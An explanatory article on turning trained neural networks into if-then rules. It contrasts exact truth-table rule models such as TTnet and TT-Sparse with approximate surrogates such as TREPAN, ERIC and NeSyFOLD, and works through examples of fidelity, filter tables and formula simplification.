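# Exact rule models and rules extracted from trained networks: what exactness guarantees and what it leaves open

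## What is the difference between rules that are the model and rules that describe it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples with known answers. After training, the weights determine the output for every input, but a person who reads them learns very little about why a particular input leads to a particular output. Since the late 1980s, researchers have therefore tried to restate trained networks as if-then rules. Some of these rule sets compute the same function as the network, while others only approximate it.

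Suppose a bank uses a small network to decide on loans. The network reads three yes/no facts about an applicant: whether her income is above a threshold, whether she has defaulted before, and whether someone has offered to guarantee the loan. An applicant with a low income, no past default and no guarantor applies. The network outputs "refuse", and the bank has to tell her why.

One analyst runs the network on all eight combinations of the three facts and finds that the output always matches a single rule: approve if there is no past default and either the income is high or there is a guarantor. A second analyst takes the network's outputs on last year's applicants and fits a simpler rule that matches most of them: approve if the income is high and there is no past default. Both rules give "refuse" for this applicant, but the second implies that only a higher income could help her, when a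 guarantor would also be enough. The first rule gets this right because it is the network's function in another notation. The second describes that function, and it is wrong about every low earner with no past default and a guarantor.

### The basic terms

A literal is a yes/no variable or its negation, such as "high income" or "no past default". A truth table lists a function's output for every combination of its inputs, so the bank's network has a table of 2³ = 8 rows. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a way of writing a rule as an OR of ANDs of literals. Anyone can turn a truth table into a DNF mechanically, by writing one AND for each row whose output is "approve" and joining them with OR. The bank's table has three such rows, which gives three ANDs and nine literals. A shorter formula with four literals computes the same function:

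(high income AND no past default) OR (guarantor AND no past default)

Fan-in is the number of input bits that a function reads, which is three for the bank's network. Each extra bit doubles the number of rows in the function's truth table, so a fan-in of 9 means 512 rows and a fan-in of 30 means more than a billion. This makes it impractical to write out the whole table of a network with hundreds of inputs, but a network can be built from smaller functions, such as convolution filters, whose tables are short. A convolution filter applies the same small function at successive positions along its input. For example, a filter with a fan-in of four, moving one step at a time over five bits, reads bits one to four and then bits two to five. If every filter has a small fan-in and yes/no inputs and outputs, each filter's table stays short however large the network grows. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues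 (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, build their networks from these filters, which they call learning truth table (LTT) filters, with a fan-in of at most nine.

A surrogate is a separate, simpler model that someone fits to imitate a network's outputs, like the second analyst's rule. Fidelity measures how well the imitation works. Write N for the network, R for the rules and D for a distribution over inputs:

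fidelity = Pr( R(x) = N(x) ), with x drawn from D

The fidelity gap is one minus this number. Fidelity depends heavily on the distribution of applicants. The second analyst's rule disagrees with the network on one combination out of eight, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all eight are equally common. If only two applicants in a hundred combine a low income, a clean record and a guarantor, it rises to 98%. If the bank then opens a scheme only for those people, fidelity among the scheme's applicants is zero, although neither the rule nor the network has changed.

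Rules are exact when R(x) = N(x) for every x in a stated domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. The domain might be all bit strings or only valid records. If the bank's network read "income above 30,000" and "income above 60,000" as two separate bits, the string "no, yes" would belong to the first domain but not the second. The definition involves no probability, so exact rules have 100% fidelity under every distribution on their domain. A perfect score on a sample doesn't show that rules are exact, because they may differ from the network on inputs the sample missed. The second analyst's rule, for example, would have scored 100% if last year's applicants had included no low earner with a clean record and a guarantor. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) builds its truth table from the examples in a dataset and calls the table "empirical" because some combinations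 may be missing and others may appear several times.

### The vocabulary of 1995

Much of the field's terminology comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, lists the five dimensions the 1995 survey uses to classify methods: the form of the rules, how far the method looks inside the network, whether it needs a special network or training regime, the quality of the rules, and how much computation extraction takes. On the second dimension, "pedagogical" methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, "decompositional" methods derive rules for each internal unit and then combine them, and "eclectic" methods mix the two approaches.

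Rule quality has four criteria. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules give the true answer, and fidelity is the share in which they give the network's answer. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify test cases alike. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction* that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. If a network wrongly refuses an applicant, rules that copy the refusal lose accuracy, while rules that approve her lose fidelity. Zhou noted that many researchers had found extracted rules to generalise better than the network they came from, in which case raising fidelity to 100% lowers accuracy to the network's level. An exact rule model inherits all of the network's mistakes, which is useful to someone looking for them but less obviously so to someone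 who just wants good predictions.

In this scheme, fidelity is a score that researchers measure once the rules exist. None of the five dimensions distinguishes a method that happened to reach 100% fidelity on a test set from one that guarantees 100% fidelity by construction.

### When the rules appear, and whether they are exact

Later writers also distinguished "ante-hoc" models, which are readable by design, from "post-hoc" explanations, which are produced after training. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) treats the two categories as mutually exclusive, classing all interpretable models as ante-hoc and all surrogates as post-hoc. This works well enough for a decision tree grown directly from data, but it conflates when someone writes the rules down with whether the rules equal the network.

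Rules are extracted from a truth-table network after training, but the network's design guarantees beforehand that the extraction will succeed. Training adjusts real-valued weights, as it does in other networks. A program then feeds each filter every possible input and records the outputs. This enumeration works whatever weights training produces, because each filter has few inputs and its inputs and outputs are all yes/no values.

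Rules written before training may not describe the trained network. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, combines rules from human experts with a network. Duch's overview *Understanding the data* explains that in networks of this family the expert rules set the initial weights, which training then changes. Towell and Shavlik therefore extracted new rules after training, and in their tests on molecular biology problems these rules closely matched the network's accuracy.

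It is more useful to ask whether anyone constrained the network for the sake of the rules, before or during training. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call the two cases "constrained" and "unconstrained", and either kind of network can yield exact or approximate rules.

Benamira and colleagues' system, TT-rules, gives exact rules by constraining the network's architecture. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, instead constrain the training, which gives only approximate rules. They add two penalties to the quantity that training minimises. The first pushes most weights towards zero, so that the network's decision boundaries tend to depend on one feature at a time, as the tests in a decision tree do. The second discourages parallel boundaries, which would waste the few remaining weights. A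 decision tree fitted to the trained network then matches it more closely, but is not guaranteed to agree with it on every input.

Rules extracted from an unconstrained network usually only approximate it. For example, TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Exact rules are also possible. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that decomposes an ordinary network completely into a list of rules, with 100% fidelity by design, and *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes an exact conversion into a decision tree. Keeping only some of the rules on the NN2Rules list makes it easier to read but lowers fidelity below 100%.

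| | Rules equal the network | Rules approximate the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network constrained for the sake of the rules | TT-rules (Benamira and colleagues) | L1-orthogonal regularisation (Schaaf and colleagues) |
| Ordinary network | NN2Rules, full list (*NN2Rules*) | TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik) |

In all four cells, the rules are obtained after training, so knowing that they are "post-hoc" in timing doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust them as a replacement for the network.

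### "Global" and "exact" in the truth-table papers

Researchers who work on truth-table networks describe their rules as "global and exact". *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) defines these terms most clearly. Global means that one set of rules covers all inputs, whereas a local explanation covers one input at a time. Exact means that the rules reproduce the model's output without approximation. Neither property implies the other. The second analyst's rule is global but inexact. The statement "this network refuses everyone with a past default" is exact for the bank's network but not global, because it doesn't explain the decisions on other applicants.

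A global set of rules may also be less informative than the word "global" suggests. The rules of Benamira and colleagues each carry a weight, rather than forming one long if-then statement. For a yes/no classification, the model adds up the weights of the rules that hold for an input, separately for each class, and chooses the class with the larger total. Recomputing a decision by hand therefore requires the weights as well as the rules, and often no single rule is the reason for the outcome. Soegeng and colleagues, who are all affiliated with a company that deploys their method commercially, themselves warn that interpretability in this sense does not guarantee that a human will understand the model.

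### Why people want one or the other

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are interpretable in themselves. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that replicates most of the first model's behaviour. She argues that any explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has no good grounds to trust the explanation or the model behind it.

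She would not consider matching outputs enough either. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate that used race could match the model's predictions well and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

Her argument also depends on interpretable models performing well enough to replace black boxes, which she supports with examples. COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting rearrest in the United States, takes more than 130 factors as input. A three-rule model using age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In her work on electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms her team compared differed in performance by at most 1%. She claims this pattern mainly for structured data with meaningful features. She grants that deep learning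 has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability there without losing accuracy.

The inference from "perfectly faithful" to "interpretable" seems weak. The full NN2Rules list is perfectly faithful to an ordinary network but could still be too long for anyone to understand. Rudin treats interpretability as domain-specific and often a matter of keeping a model sparse, so exactness alone does not meet her standard. Her complaint that explanations are unfaithful does not apply to truth-table rules, but whether those rules are interpretable depends on their size and on what their literals represent.

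Those who extract rules start with a network that already exists. Andrews and colleagues feared that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way of explaining them. Zhou argued that on some problems a network is more accurate than the alternatives, and making it comprehensible lets people use that accuracy. Where the network is not more accurate, he added, one should simply use the alternative, which is close to Rudin's own position. They differ largely on the empirical question of how often a network beats every readable model on a task that matters. Rudin reported that she had yet to meet a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

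Zhou also separated two goals that researchers had been confusing. Someone who extracts rules to get a good, readable predictor should judge them by accuracy and can ignore fidelity, while the reverse holds for someone who wants to understand how a trained network works. An auditor who receives a network already in service has the second goal. Truth-table filters cannot help with that network, because the bank would have had to choose them before training.

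## How does a trained filter become an exact rule?

The bank could have built its network as a Truth Table net (TTnet), which is made of learning truth table filters. Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues say in *Truth Table Net* (2024) that they took its design principle from ciphers, which scramble a message by passing it repeatedly through small substitution tables. A table for the whole cipher would be too large to write out, but the small ones are easy. The designer of a TTnet likewise keeps every filter small enough to write out as a table.

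### Three constraints on the filter

A TTnet filter can read only a few bits. *Truth Table Net* allows 16, while the 2023 rules paper by Benamira and colleagues allows nine. Sixteen bits give a table of 65,536 rows, which Benamira and colleagues say a standard PC can compute in under a millisecond.

Ordinary convolution filters read far more than this. At each position, a filter usually reads every channel, meaning every parallel stream of values that its layer receives, so a filter that spans four positions and 32 channels reads 128 bits. *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2022) keeps each filter under the limit by splitting the channels into groups, each with its own filter. In the paper's example, a filter over five positions and four channels would need a table of 2²⁰ rows, or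 just over a million. Splitting the channels into two groups of two gives two filters of ten bits each, with 1,024 rows apiece, but neither filter can combine information from both groups.

A filter's inputs and outputs are all 0s and 1s, but its weights and intermediate values are real numbers. A step function converts the filter's final sum to 1 if it is positive and to 0 otherwise. The better-known binary neural networks also restrict their weights to −1 and +1. That doesn't make their functions easier to tabulate, because the length of a table depends only on the number of input bits, and their neurons usually have too many for a table to be practical.

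A filter also needs a nonlinear function between its two convolutions. Two convolutions with nothing between them amount to a single weighted sum, and Benamira, Guérand and colleagues report that networks of such filters cannot learn complex tasks such as image classification. In their design, the first convolution produces several intermediate values, which pass through a nonlinear function before the second convolution combines them. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The filter still takes the same input bits, so its table doesn't get longer.

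The step function is hard to train by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the network's error. A small change usually doesn't alter a step's output at all. TTnets get round this with the straight-through estimator, which uses the real step to compute outputs but treats the step's output as if it rose and fell with its input when computing gradients. The resulting gradients are inexact, which may affect how good the final weights are. This doesn't affect whether the rules are exact, because the finished network uses only the real step.

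Hardware engineers had already reached some of these ideas in pursuit of speed. Akhauri (2019), in *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks*, a thesis from the LogicNets project, treats each neuron as a Boolean function so that it fits into the lookup tables of an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. The weights keep their full precision, as in a TTnet, but the inputs and outputs are reduced to a few bits. A neuron with three 16-bit inputs and a 16-bit output would need a table of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits. Even a few extra input bits matter. On a chip built from six-input tables, a neuron with seven input bits takes three tables and one with eleven takes 43. An earlier system called LUTNet, as Akhauri describes it, started from a pruned binary network and moved some of its operations into lookup tables. Both projects were meant for uses such as filtering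 particle-physics data at CERN, where people did not particularly need to read the tables. Chatterjee had proposed a network made of truth tables in 2018, but Benamira and colleagues note that it did not scale beyond MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

### One filter worked by hand

The 2023 and 2024 papers both illustrate the method with the same small filter, which reads four bits, x0 to x3. Its first convolution looks at three neighbouring bits at a time. Call them a, b and c. It computes four sums and applies ReLU to each:

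A = ReLU(10a − b + 3c)
B = ReLU(6a − 5b + 4c)
C = ReLU(4a + 4b − 3c)
D = ReLU(4a + 4b + 3c)

It does this at two positions, first for x0, x1, x2 and then for x1, x2, x3. The second convolution multiplies the eight results by weights of its own, three of which are zero, and adds them up:

S = −5A₁ + 9C₁ − 5D₁ − 5A₂ + 4B₂

The subscripts give the position. The filter outputs 1 if S is positive.

For the input 0001, the first position contains 000, so every value there is zero. The second contains 001, which gives A₂ = 3 and B₂ = 4. The total is −15 + 16 = 1, and the filter outputs 1.

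For 0010, the first position contains 001, so A₁ = 3 and D₁ = 3, and ReLU changes C₁ from −3 to 0. The second position contains 010, and ReLU changes the negative values of A₂ and B₂ to 0. The total is −15 − 15 = −30, so the output is 0.

For the input 0100, the first position contributes 9 × 4 − 5 × 4 = 16 and the second contributes −5 × 10 + 4 × 6 = −26. The total, −10, is closer, but the output is again 0.

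The same arithmetic for all sixteen inputs gives these values of S:

| | x2x3 = 00 | x2x3 = 01 | x2x3 = 10 | x2x3 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0x1 = 00 | 0 | **1** | −30 | −40 |
| x0x1 = 01 | −10 | −9 | −77 | −76 |
| x0x1 = 10 | −34 | −33 | −91 | −101 |
| x0x1 = 11 | −39 | −38 | −111 | −110 |

Only 0001 has a positive sum, so the filter computes the rule

x3 AND NOT x0 AND NOT x1 AND NOT x2

Once we have this rule, we no longer need the twenty weights. The sum for 0000 is exactly zero, and Benamira and colleagues define the step as (1 + sgn(x))/2, which would equal one half at zero under the usual convention that sgn(0) = 0. Their truth table has a 0 in that row, so a sum of zero counts as "no".

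This filter doesn't need its ReLU. Without it, the two convolutions reduce to the single sum −34x0 − 5x1 − 72x2 + x3, which is also positive only for 0001. A nonlinearity is needed only for functions that no single weighted sum can compute.

### Shortening the formula

The filter's formula can't be simplified because only one row is positive. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2022) work through a more instructive one-layer filter, with weights 10, −1, 3 and −5. Its sum is positive for ten of the sixteen inputs: 0010, 0110 and all eight that begin with 1. Writing one AND for each positive row gives ten ANDs and forty literals.

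The Quine-McCluskey algorithm shortens such a formula by merging rows that differ in a single bit. The rows 0010 and 0110 differ only in x1, so x1 is irrelevant to them, and one term covers both. The rows 1010 and 1110 merge in the same way. The two merged terms then differ only in x0, so they merge again into x2 AND NOT x3. The eight rows that begin with 1 eventually merge into the single literal x0. When no further merging is possible, the algorithm looks for the smallest set of merged terms that covers every positive row. Here it returns

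x0 OR (x2 AND NOT x3)

which has three literals and the same output as the original formula on all sixteen rows.

The computation needed to find the shortest formula becomes very large as n grows. Benamira and colleagues find an optimal formula for up to 12 bits, and for 13 to 16 bits they find a compact one that may not be the shortest. A longer formula is still exact because every merge preserves the function, but there is more to read.

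### From a formula to rules about people

The variables x0 to x3 are only places in the filter's window, and they acquire meaning when the filter lands on particular features. Benamira and colleagues apply the four-bit filter to a record of five yes/no facts, in this order: male, went to university, married, born in the US, born in the UK. The filter moves one place at a time, so it covers two patches, and substituting the feature names into the formula gives one rule for each:

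- born in the US AND NOT male AND NOT university AND NOT married
- born in the UK AND NOT university AND NOT married AND NOT born in the US

A filter of n bits that moves s places at a time over a record of L bits covers ⌊(L − n)/s⌋ + 1 patches. Benamira and colleagues print this formula without the "+ 1", which would give one patch for their own example, where there are two.

The last literal in the UK rule is redundant because nobody is born in both countries. Benamira and colleagues remove it by marking the impossible combinations as don't-care rows, which changes the domain on which the rules are exact.

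Both rules come from one truth table, which saves work but seems a little odd for this sort of data. Applying the same small function everywhere makes sense for a photograph, where an edge can appear anywhere, but the columns of a personnel record have no natural order. Here "male" is first and "born in the UK" is last, so no patch contains both. This filter therefore cannot produce a rule about men born in the UK, though a different column order could have allowed one.

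Real records also contain numbers, such as years of education, which the network must turn into bits. During training, it learns a threshold for each numerical feature, and it passes on only whether the value exceeds that threshold. A literal might therefore be "more than 11 years of education".

TTnets for images usually stack several layers of filters, and the second layer takes the first layer's output bits as its input. A literal in a second-layer rule is therefore a hidden literal, which stands for "this first-layer filter outputs 1 at this position", not for a named feature. Replacing each hidden literal with its first-layer formula expresses the rule in the original features, but the rule can then involve more of them. If both layers use four-bit filters that move one place at a time over a single channel, it involves up to seven original features. The expanded formula is still exact,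 but it may be much longer.

### Combining the rules by a weighted vote

The network's final layer combines the rules by the weighted vote described earlier, in which the class with the larger total wins. For a yes/no prediction, Benamira and colleagues count a tie as a "no", and they also predict "no" for anyone who satisfies none of the rules.

The weights can be real-valued or binary. Real-valued weights let the model also predict quantities, such as house prices. A sparse binary layer drops many of the rules and counts the remaining ones equally. One model with a binary layer uses 1994 census data to predict whether an American adult earned more than $50,000 a year. Its first rule holds for anyone who has more than 11 years of education, or capital gains or capital losses above certain amounts. A person who satisfies the rule gets one positive point, and the model predicts a high income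 if the positive points outnumber the negative ones.

Simple votes can still be hard to follow when there are many of them. *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin, 2023) describes a breast cancer model with 24 rules and prints two as examples. A doctor who reads those two knows exactly when they apply, but the other 22 could outweigh them.

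One could in principle treat the vote as another Boolean function and convert it to a DNF by listing its truth table. With 24 rules, the table would have 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) rows, and the resulting DNF would probably be unreadable. The final layer remains a sum instead.

### Why listing every row amounts to a proof

The census data, once converted to yes/no features, has 100 bits per person. That allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to run through the network. The argument for equality therefore covers one filter at a time.

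A filter with nine input bits can receive only 512 different inputs, whatever the rest of the record contains. If a program runs the filter on all 512 and records the outputs, the resulting table is the same function as the filter, so replacing the filter with the table changes no bit anywhere in the network. Every other filter can be replaced in the same way, including those in later layers, because each still receives the same bits as before. The final layer also receives the same bits, and its weights are unchanged, so it gives the same answer. This holds for all 2¹⁰⁰ records, including impossible ones such as a person born in two countries. Each filter needs only one table, built from 512 evaluations, however many patches it covers.

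A random sample can easily miss the one input that matters, even with the four-bit filter. The filter outputs 1 for only one of its sixteen inputs, so someone whose tests miss that input will conclude that it always outputs 0. The chance of missing it is (15/16)¹⁶, or about 36%, with sixteen random draws, and still 4% with fifty. Testing each of the sixteen inputs once is certain to find it.

More sampling would eventually find the exceptional row in a four-bit filter's truth table, but a billion test records would cover less than one part in 10²⁰ of the whole network's possible inputs. Without some knowledge of the network's structure, agreement on those records does not guarantee agreement on the rest.

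### Letting each node choose its inputs

TT-Sparse, the 2026 system of Soegeng and colleagues, removes the dependence on column order by replacing the sliding filters with nodes that each learn which k features to use from anywhere in the record. The reported results are for k between 2 and 6, so none of their tables has more than 64 rows.

Each possible connection between a feature and a node has two adjustable numbers, a score and a weight. The node uses only the k features with the highest scores. It sums the weights of whichever of these features equal 1, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is positive.

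Picking the top k is an all-or-nothing choice, so it causes the same trouble for gradient descent as the step function. If a feature just misses the cut, a small rise in its score changes nothing, and training gets no hint that the feature might have been useful. Soegeng and colleagues again use one rule for computing outputs and a smoother one for computing gradients. The smooth version gives feature i, with score sᵢ, a partial selection of

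πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The program chooses c so that the partial selections πᵢ add up to k. Among all values with that sum, the formula gives those that maximise the total selected score plus τ times an entropy term, which is largest when every πᵢ is one half. The temperature τ controls how far the smooth version departs from a strict choice.

Suppose four features have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the node can read two. At τ = 1, the constant c is zero and the partial selections are 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. The node reads only the features with scores 3 and 1 when the network computes an output, but the feature with score −1 also counts, at 0.27, when the program computes gradients. If reading that feature would have reduced the error, its score tends to rise, and it may eventually replace the feature with score 1. At τ = 0.1, the selections are almost exactly 1,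 1, 0 and 0, so only features with nearly tied scores are likely to change places. Soegeng and colleagues tried temperatures between 0.001 and 0.05.

They also tried training a network with all its connections and removing most of them afterwards, which worked less well on the four datasets they tested. When they predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, one such method made the nodes small enough to tabulate only when the penalty was so strong that the model's predictions were useless. They attribute this to the network spreading information across all its connections when fan-in is unlimited, so that later pruning destroys what it has learnt.

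After training, TT-Sparse prunes the network slightly and adjusts the remaining weights. A program then lists each node's 2ᵏ truth-table rows and passes them to Quine-McCluskey, so the rules describe the pruned network. By default, the program also treats input combinations that never occur in the training data as don't-care rows, which weakens the guarantee for new kinds of input.

The final layer reads the original features as well as the nodes' outputs, so a model can mix single-feature terms with longer rules. Soegeng and colleagues give one that estimates the probability of heart disease. It starts from −1.04, adds 0.97 for angina during exercise and 1.13 for a flat slope on one part of the electrocardiogram, and has three more terms that apply only under certain conditions. A patient with both signs, a cholesterol reading of 240, and no values that trigger the other terms has a total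 of 1.06, which gives a probability of σ(1.06), or 74%.

Another term adds 1.40 under any of several conditions, one of which is that cholesterol is below about 168 and the patient's chest pain is neither typical nor atypical angina. If the same patient has a cholesterol reading of 160 and neither type of angina, the total rises to 2.46 and the probability to 92%. The rules make this pattern visible but don't explain why lower cholesterol should mean a higher risk, which a cardiologist would probably want to know.

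### What a single node cannot compute

Each TT-Sparse node computes one weighted sum and compares it with zero. Functions that can be computed this way are called linearly separable, and the bank's loan rule from the previous section is one of them. Its sum can use a weight of 1 for high income, 1 for a guarantor and 2 for a clean record, with 2.5 subtracted. The total is positive exactly when the applicant has a clean record and at least one of the other two.

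The rule "exactly one of these two bits is 1" is not linearly separable. Suppose a single node with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b could compute it. The node must output 1 when either bit is on alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. It must output 0 when both bits are off or both are on, so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

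A TTnet filter can compute this function, given enough intermediate values, because it contains a nonlinearity. Soegeng and colleagues write in their introduction that truth-table nodes can represent any Boolean function of their inputs, but they later acknowledge that their own nodes cannot. When they trained single nodes on all 256 Boolean functions of three bits, the nodes could fit only 104 (40.6%). The share falls quickly as inputs are added. Of the 65,536 functions of four bits, only 1,882 (less than 3%) are linearly separable.

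This limitation matters less because the final layer can combine nodes. One node can compute "at least one of the two bits is on" and another "both bits are on". With weights of +1 and −1, their total is positive only when exactly one bit is on. Soegeng and colleagues also built a version of the node with a nonlinear layer inside, which fitted all 256 three-bit functions, but the plain node predicted better on 24 of 27 real datasets. They think the restriction discourages needlessly complicated rules, which seems plausible for tables of this kind. So far, the evidence comes only from the system's developers.

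The restriction may matter more to the person reading the rules. A model that depends on "exactly one of the two" has to represent it as two separate rules with opposite weights, and neither rule contains the condition the model is using.

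## How are rules extracted from an ordinary trained network, and how closely do they match it?

If the bank already uses an ordinary network, the rules it extracts will usually give a different result from the network for some applicants. How often this happens depends on the extraction method and on how much information each step loses.

### Querying the network

The simplest method is to feed the network many inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the results. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, grows a decision tree this way. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. If each test splits the records evenly, 1,000 past loan applications leave only about eight per branch after seven tests. An analyst can make up more applicants who would reach a given branch and have the network classify them. *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks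 With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) places TREPAN among methods that have the network label especially important inputs, such as those in regions that the training examples cover poorly.

Querying works on any model because it doesn't require access to the network's internals. But the tree is fitted to a sample of the network's behaviour, so it can only extrapolate to inputs unlike those in the sample. The tree also has to be small enough to read, so it gives the same answer for some inputs that the network treats differently.

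The alternative is to find rules for individual parts of the network. According to *NN2Rules*, earlier methods of this kind assumed a single hidden layer of units whose outputs lie close to 0 or 1. Burkhardt and colleagues report that in 1993 Kane and Milgram trained networks with almost binary units and built a truth table for each unit, a method that resembles the later truth-table filter.

Each filter in an ordinary convolutional network produces a grid of real numbers, so extracting yes/no rules about the filters requires turning the grids into bits first.

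### ERIC: one bit per filter

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, do this for networks that nobody trained with rules in mind. They call the filters "kernels". Their procedure for a single layer has five steps:

1. Run all the training images through the network. For each image, every kernel in the chosen layer produces a grid of responses, one for each position.
2. Add up the absolute values in each grid, which gives one number per kernel per image.
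3. Set each kernel's threshold at its average number over the training images. The kernel's bit is "true" for images above the threshold and "false" for the others.
4. Grow a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these bits. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, and if the images at the end of a path have different outputs, the rule gives the most common one.
5. Simplify the rules. For example, if "A and B" and "A and not B" lead to the same answer, merge them into "A".

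A person then looks at the ten training images that activate each kernel most strongly and names the kernel. One resulting rule is "crowd AND NOT grass → street".

The rules replace only the last part of the network. Classifying a new image still requires running the convolutional layers up to the chosen one, because every condition in the rules is a hidden literal that stands for a kernel's response.

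Steps 2 and 3 discard much of the information in a kernel's responses. On a grid with four positions, a strong response in one corner (4, 0, 0, 0) has the same total as a weak response everywhere (1, 1, 1, 1). If the threshold is 4, totals of 4.1 and 40 both give "true", while 3.9 gives "false". The network's later layers receive the full grids and may treat all these cases differently. Step 4 discards more information, because the tree stops growing after a fixed number of tests and then predicts the majority class.

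Truth-table networks also pass single bits from layer to layer, but the network itself computes with those bits, whereas ERIC uses bits only in the extracted rules. Writing a truth-table network as rules therefore loses no information.

If two images have the same bits but different network outputs, no rule about the bits can match the network on both. This may not happen often in the layer that Townsend and colleagues use, since the two images would have to agree on all 512 kernels. Finding short rules that still hold for new images is probably harder.

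ERIC was tested on ten sets of photographs, each combining three of five kinds of road scene. For each set, VGG16, a standard image network with thirteen convolutional layers, was trained, and ERIC extracted rules from the last of those layers using a decision tree five tests deep. Each resulting program had between 25 and 36 rules, with 127 to 197 conditions in total. On test images, the programs were on average 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks, with differences ranging from 0.1 to 21.3 points.

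These are differences in accuracy, and Townsend and colleagues show fidelity only in plots. Accuracy does put limits on fidelity, though. If the rules and the network give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a difference in accuracy can only come from cases where they disagree. And they must agree whenever both are right. Therefore

acc(N) + acc(R) − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |acc(N) − acc(R)|

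For driveways, forest roads and streets, the network was right on 90.9% of test images and the rules on 69.6%, so fidelity was between 60.5% and 78.7%. For desert roads, forest roads and highways, the network was right on 81.5% and the rules on 81.4%. Fidelity there could have been anywhere from 62.9% to 99.9%, because the two might have made their mistakes on different images.

Deeper trees raised fidelity and made the programs longer. When Townsend and colleagues extracted rules from several layers and chained them, accuracy fell with each added layer and the program grew exponentially.

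### Short rules on small datasets

Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, got much higher fidelity from ERIC with trees only three tests deep, which can yield at most eight rules. Fidelity was 91.1% for a network that classified faces as male or female, 97.9% for one that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and 99.7% for one that detected COVID-19.

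All three tasks have only two classes, so the rules and the network have fewer ways to disagree. The datasets are also small. The lung-fluid task had 80 validation images, so each image accounts for 1.25 percentage points. The researchers don't say whether they measured fidelity on training or validation images.

The COVID-19 images came from one collection and the healthy ones from another. One extracted rule used a kernel that responded to how grey the image was, which Ngan and colleagues call medically unjustified. If a difference between the collections is enough to separate the classes, a short rule can easily match the network.

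These networks also differed somewhat from ordinary ones, because Ngan and colleagues trained them with Elite BackProp, which encourages each class to rely on a few kernels that respond strongly and rarely. This makes the later conversion to bits less destructive, but the method can't be used on a network that has already been trained.

### NeSyFOLD: rules with exceptions

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) also reduces each kernel in the last convolutional layer to one bit. It squares the kernel's responses, adds them and takes the square root of the total, so a strong response in one place counts for more than weak responses spread over the grid. In the earlier example, 4, 0, 0, 0 gives 4 and 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 2. The threshold is 0.6 times the kernel's average plus 0.7 times its standard deviation.

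The main difference from ERIC is in the rules. A learning algorithm called FOLD-SE-M looks for a condition that covers many images of one class, then for exceptions to it and exceptions to those exceptions. A rule might be "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless exception 1 applies", with another rule to define exception 1. The program tries the rules in order. One setting limits how many images of other classes the main part of a rule may cover, and another sets the minimum number of images a rule must apply to. These settings keep the rules short by allowing some errors.

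Padalkar and colleagues ran the system five times on each of seven image datasets, using held-out test images. For bathrooms and bedrooms, the rules gave the same classification as the network on 93% of images and contained 28 conditions. Agreement fell to 67% with five kinds of room and 46% with ten. They attribute the general decline to the conversion into bits, since more kernels must be involved when there are more classes.

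The number of classes can't fully explain how often the rules match the network. On a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, they matched it 75% of the time, far more often than on ten kinds of room. The network was 98% accurate on the signs but only 70% accurate on the rooms, so its kernels may have been worse at distinguishing rooms. Padalkar and colleagues also learned the ten-room rules from only the 10% of training images in each class that the network classified most confidently, so the rules may have worked poorly on less clear test images.

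The paper reports an average fidelity of 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC. NeSyFOLD's average covers seven datasets, but ERIC's covers only five, because its fidelity was unavailable for the other two, where NeSyFOLD scored 94% and 83%. On the five shared datasets, NeSyFOLD averages 73%, which reduces its lead from eight points to between three and four. ERIC's code is also proprietary, so its figures come from its developers' papers and the networks they trained.

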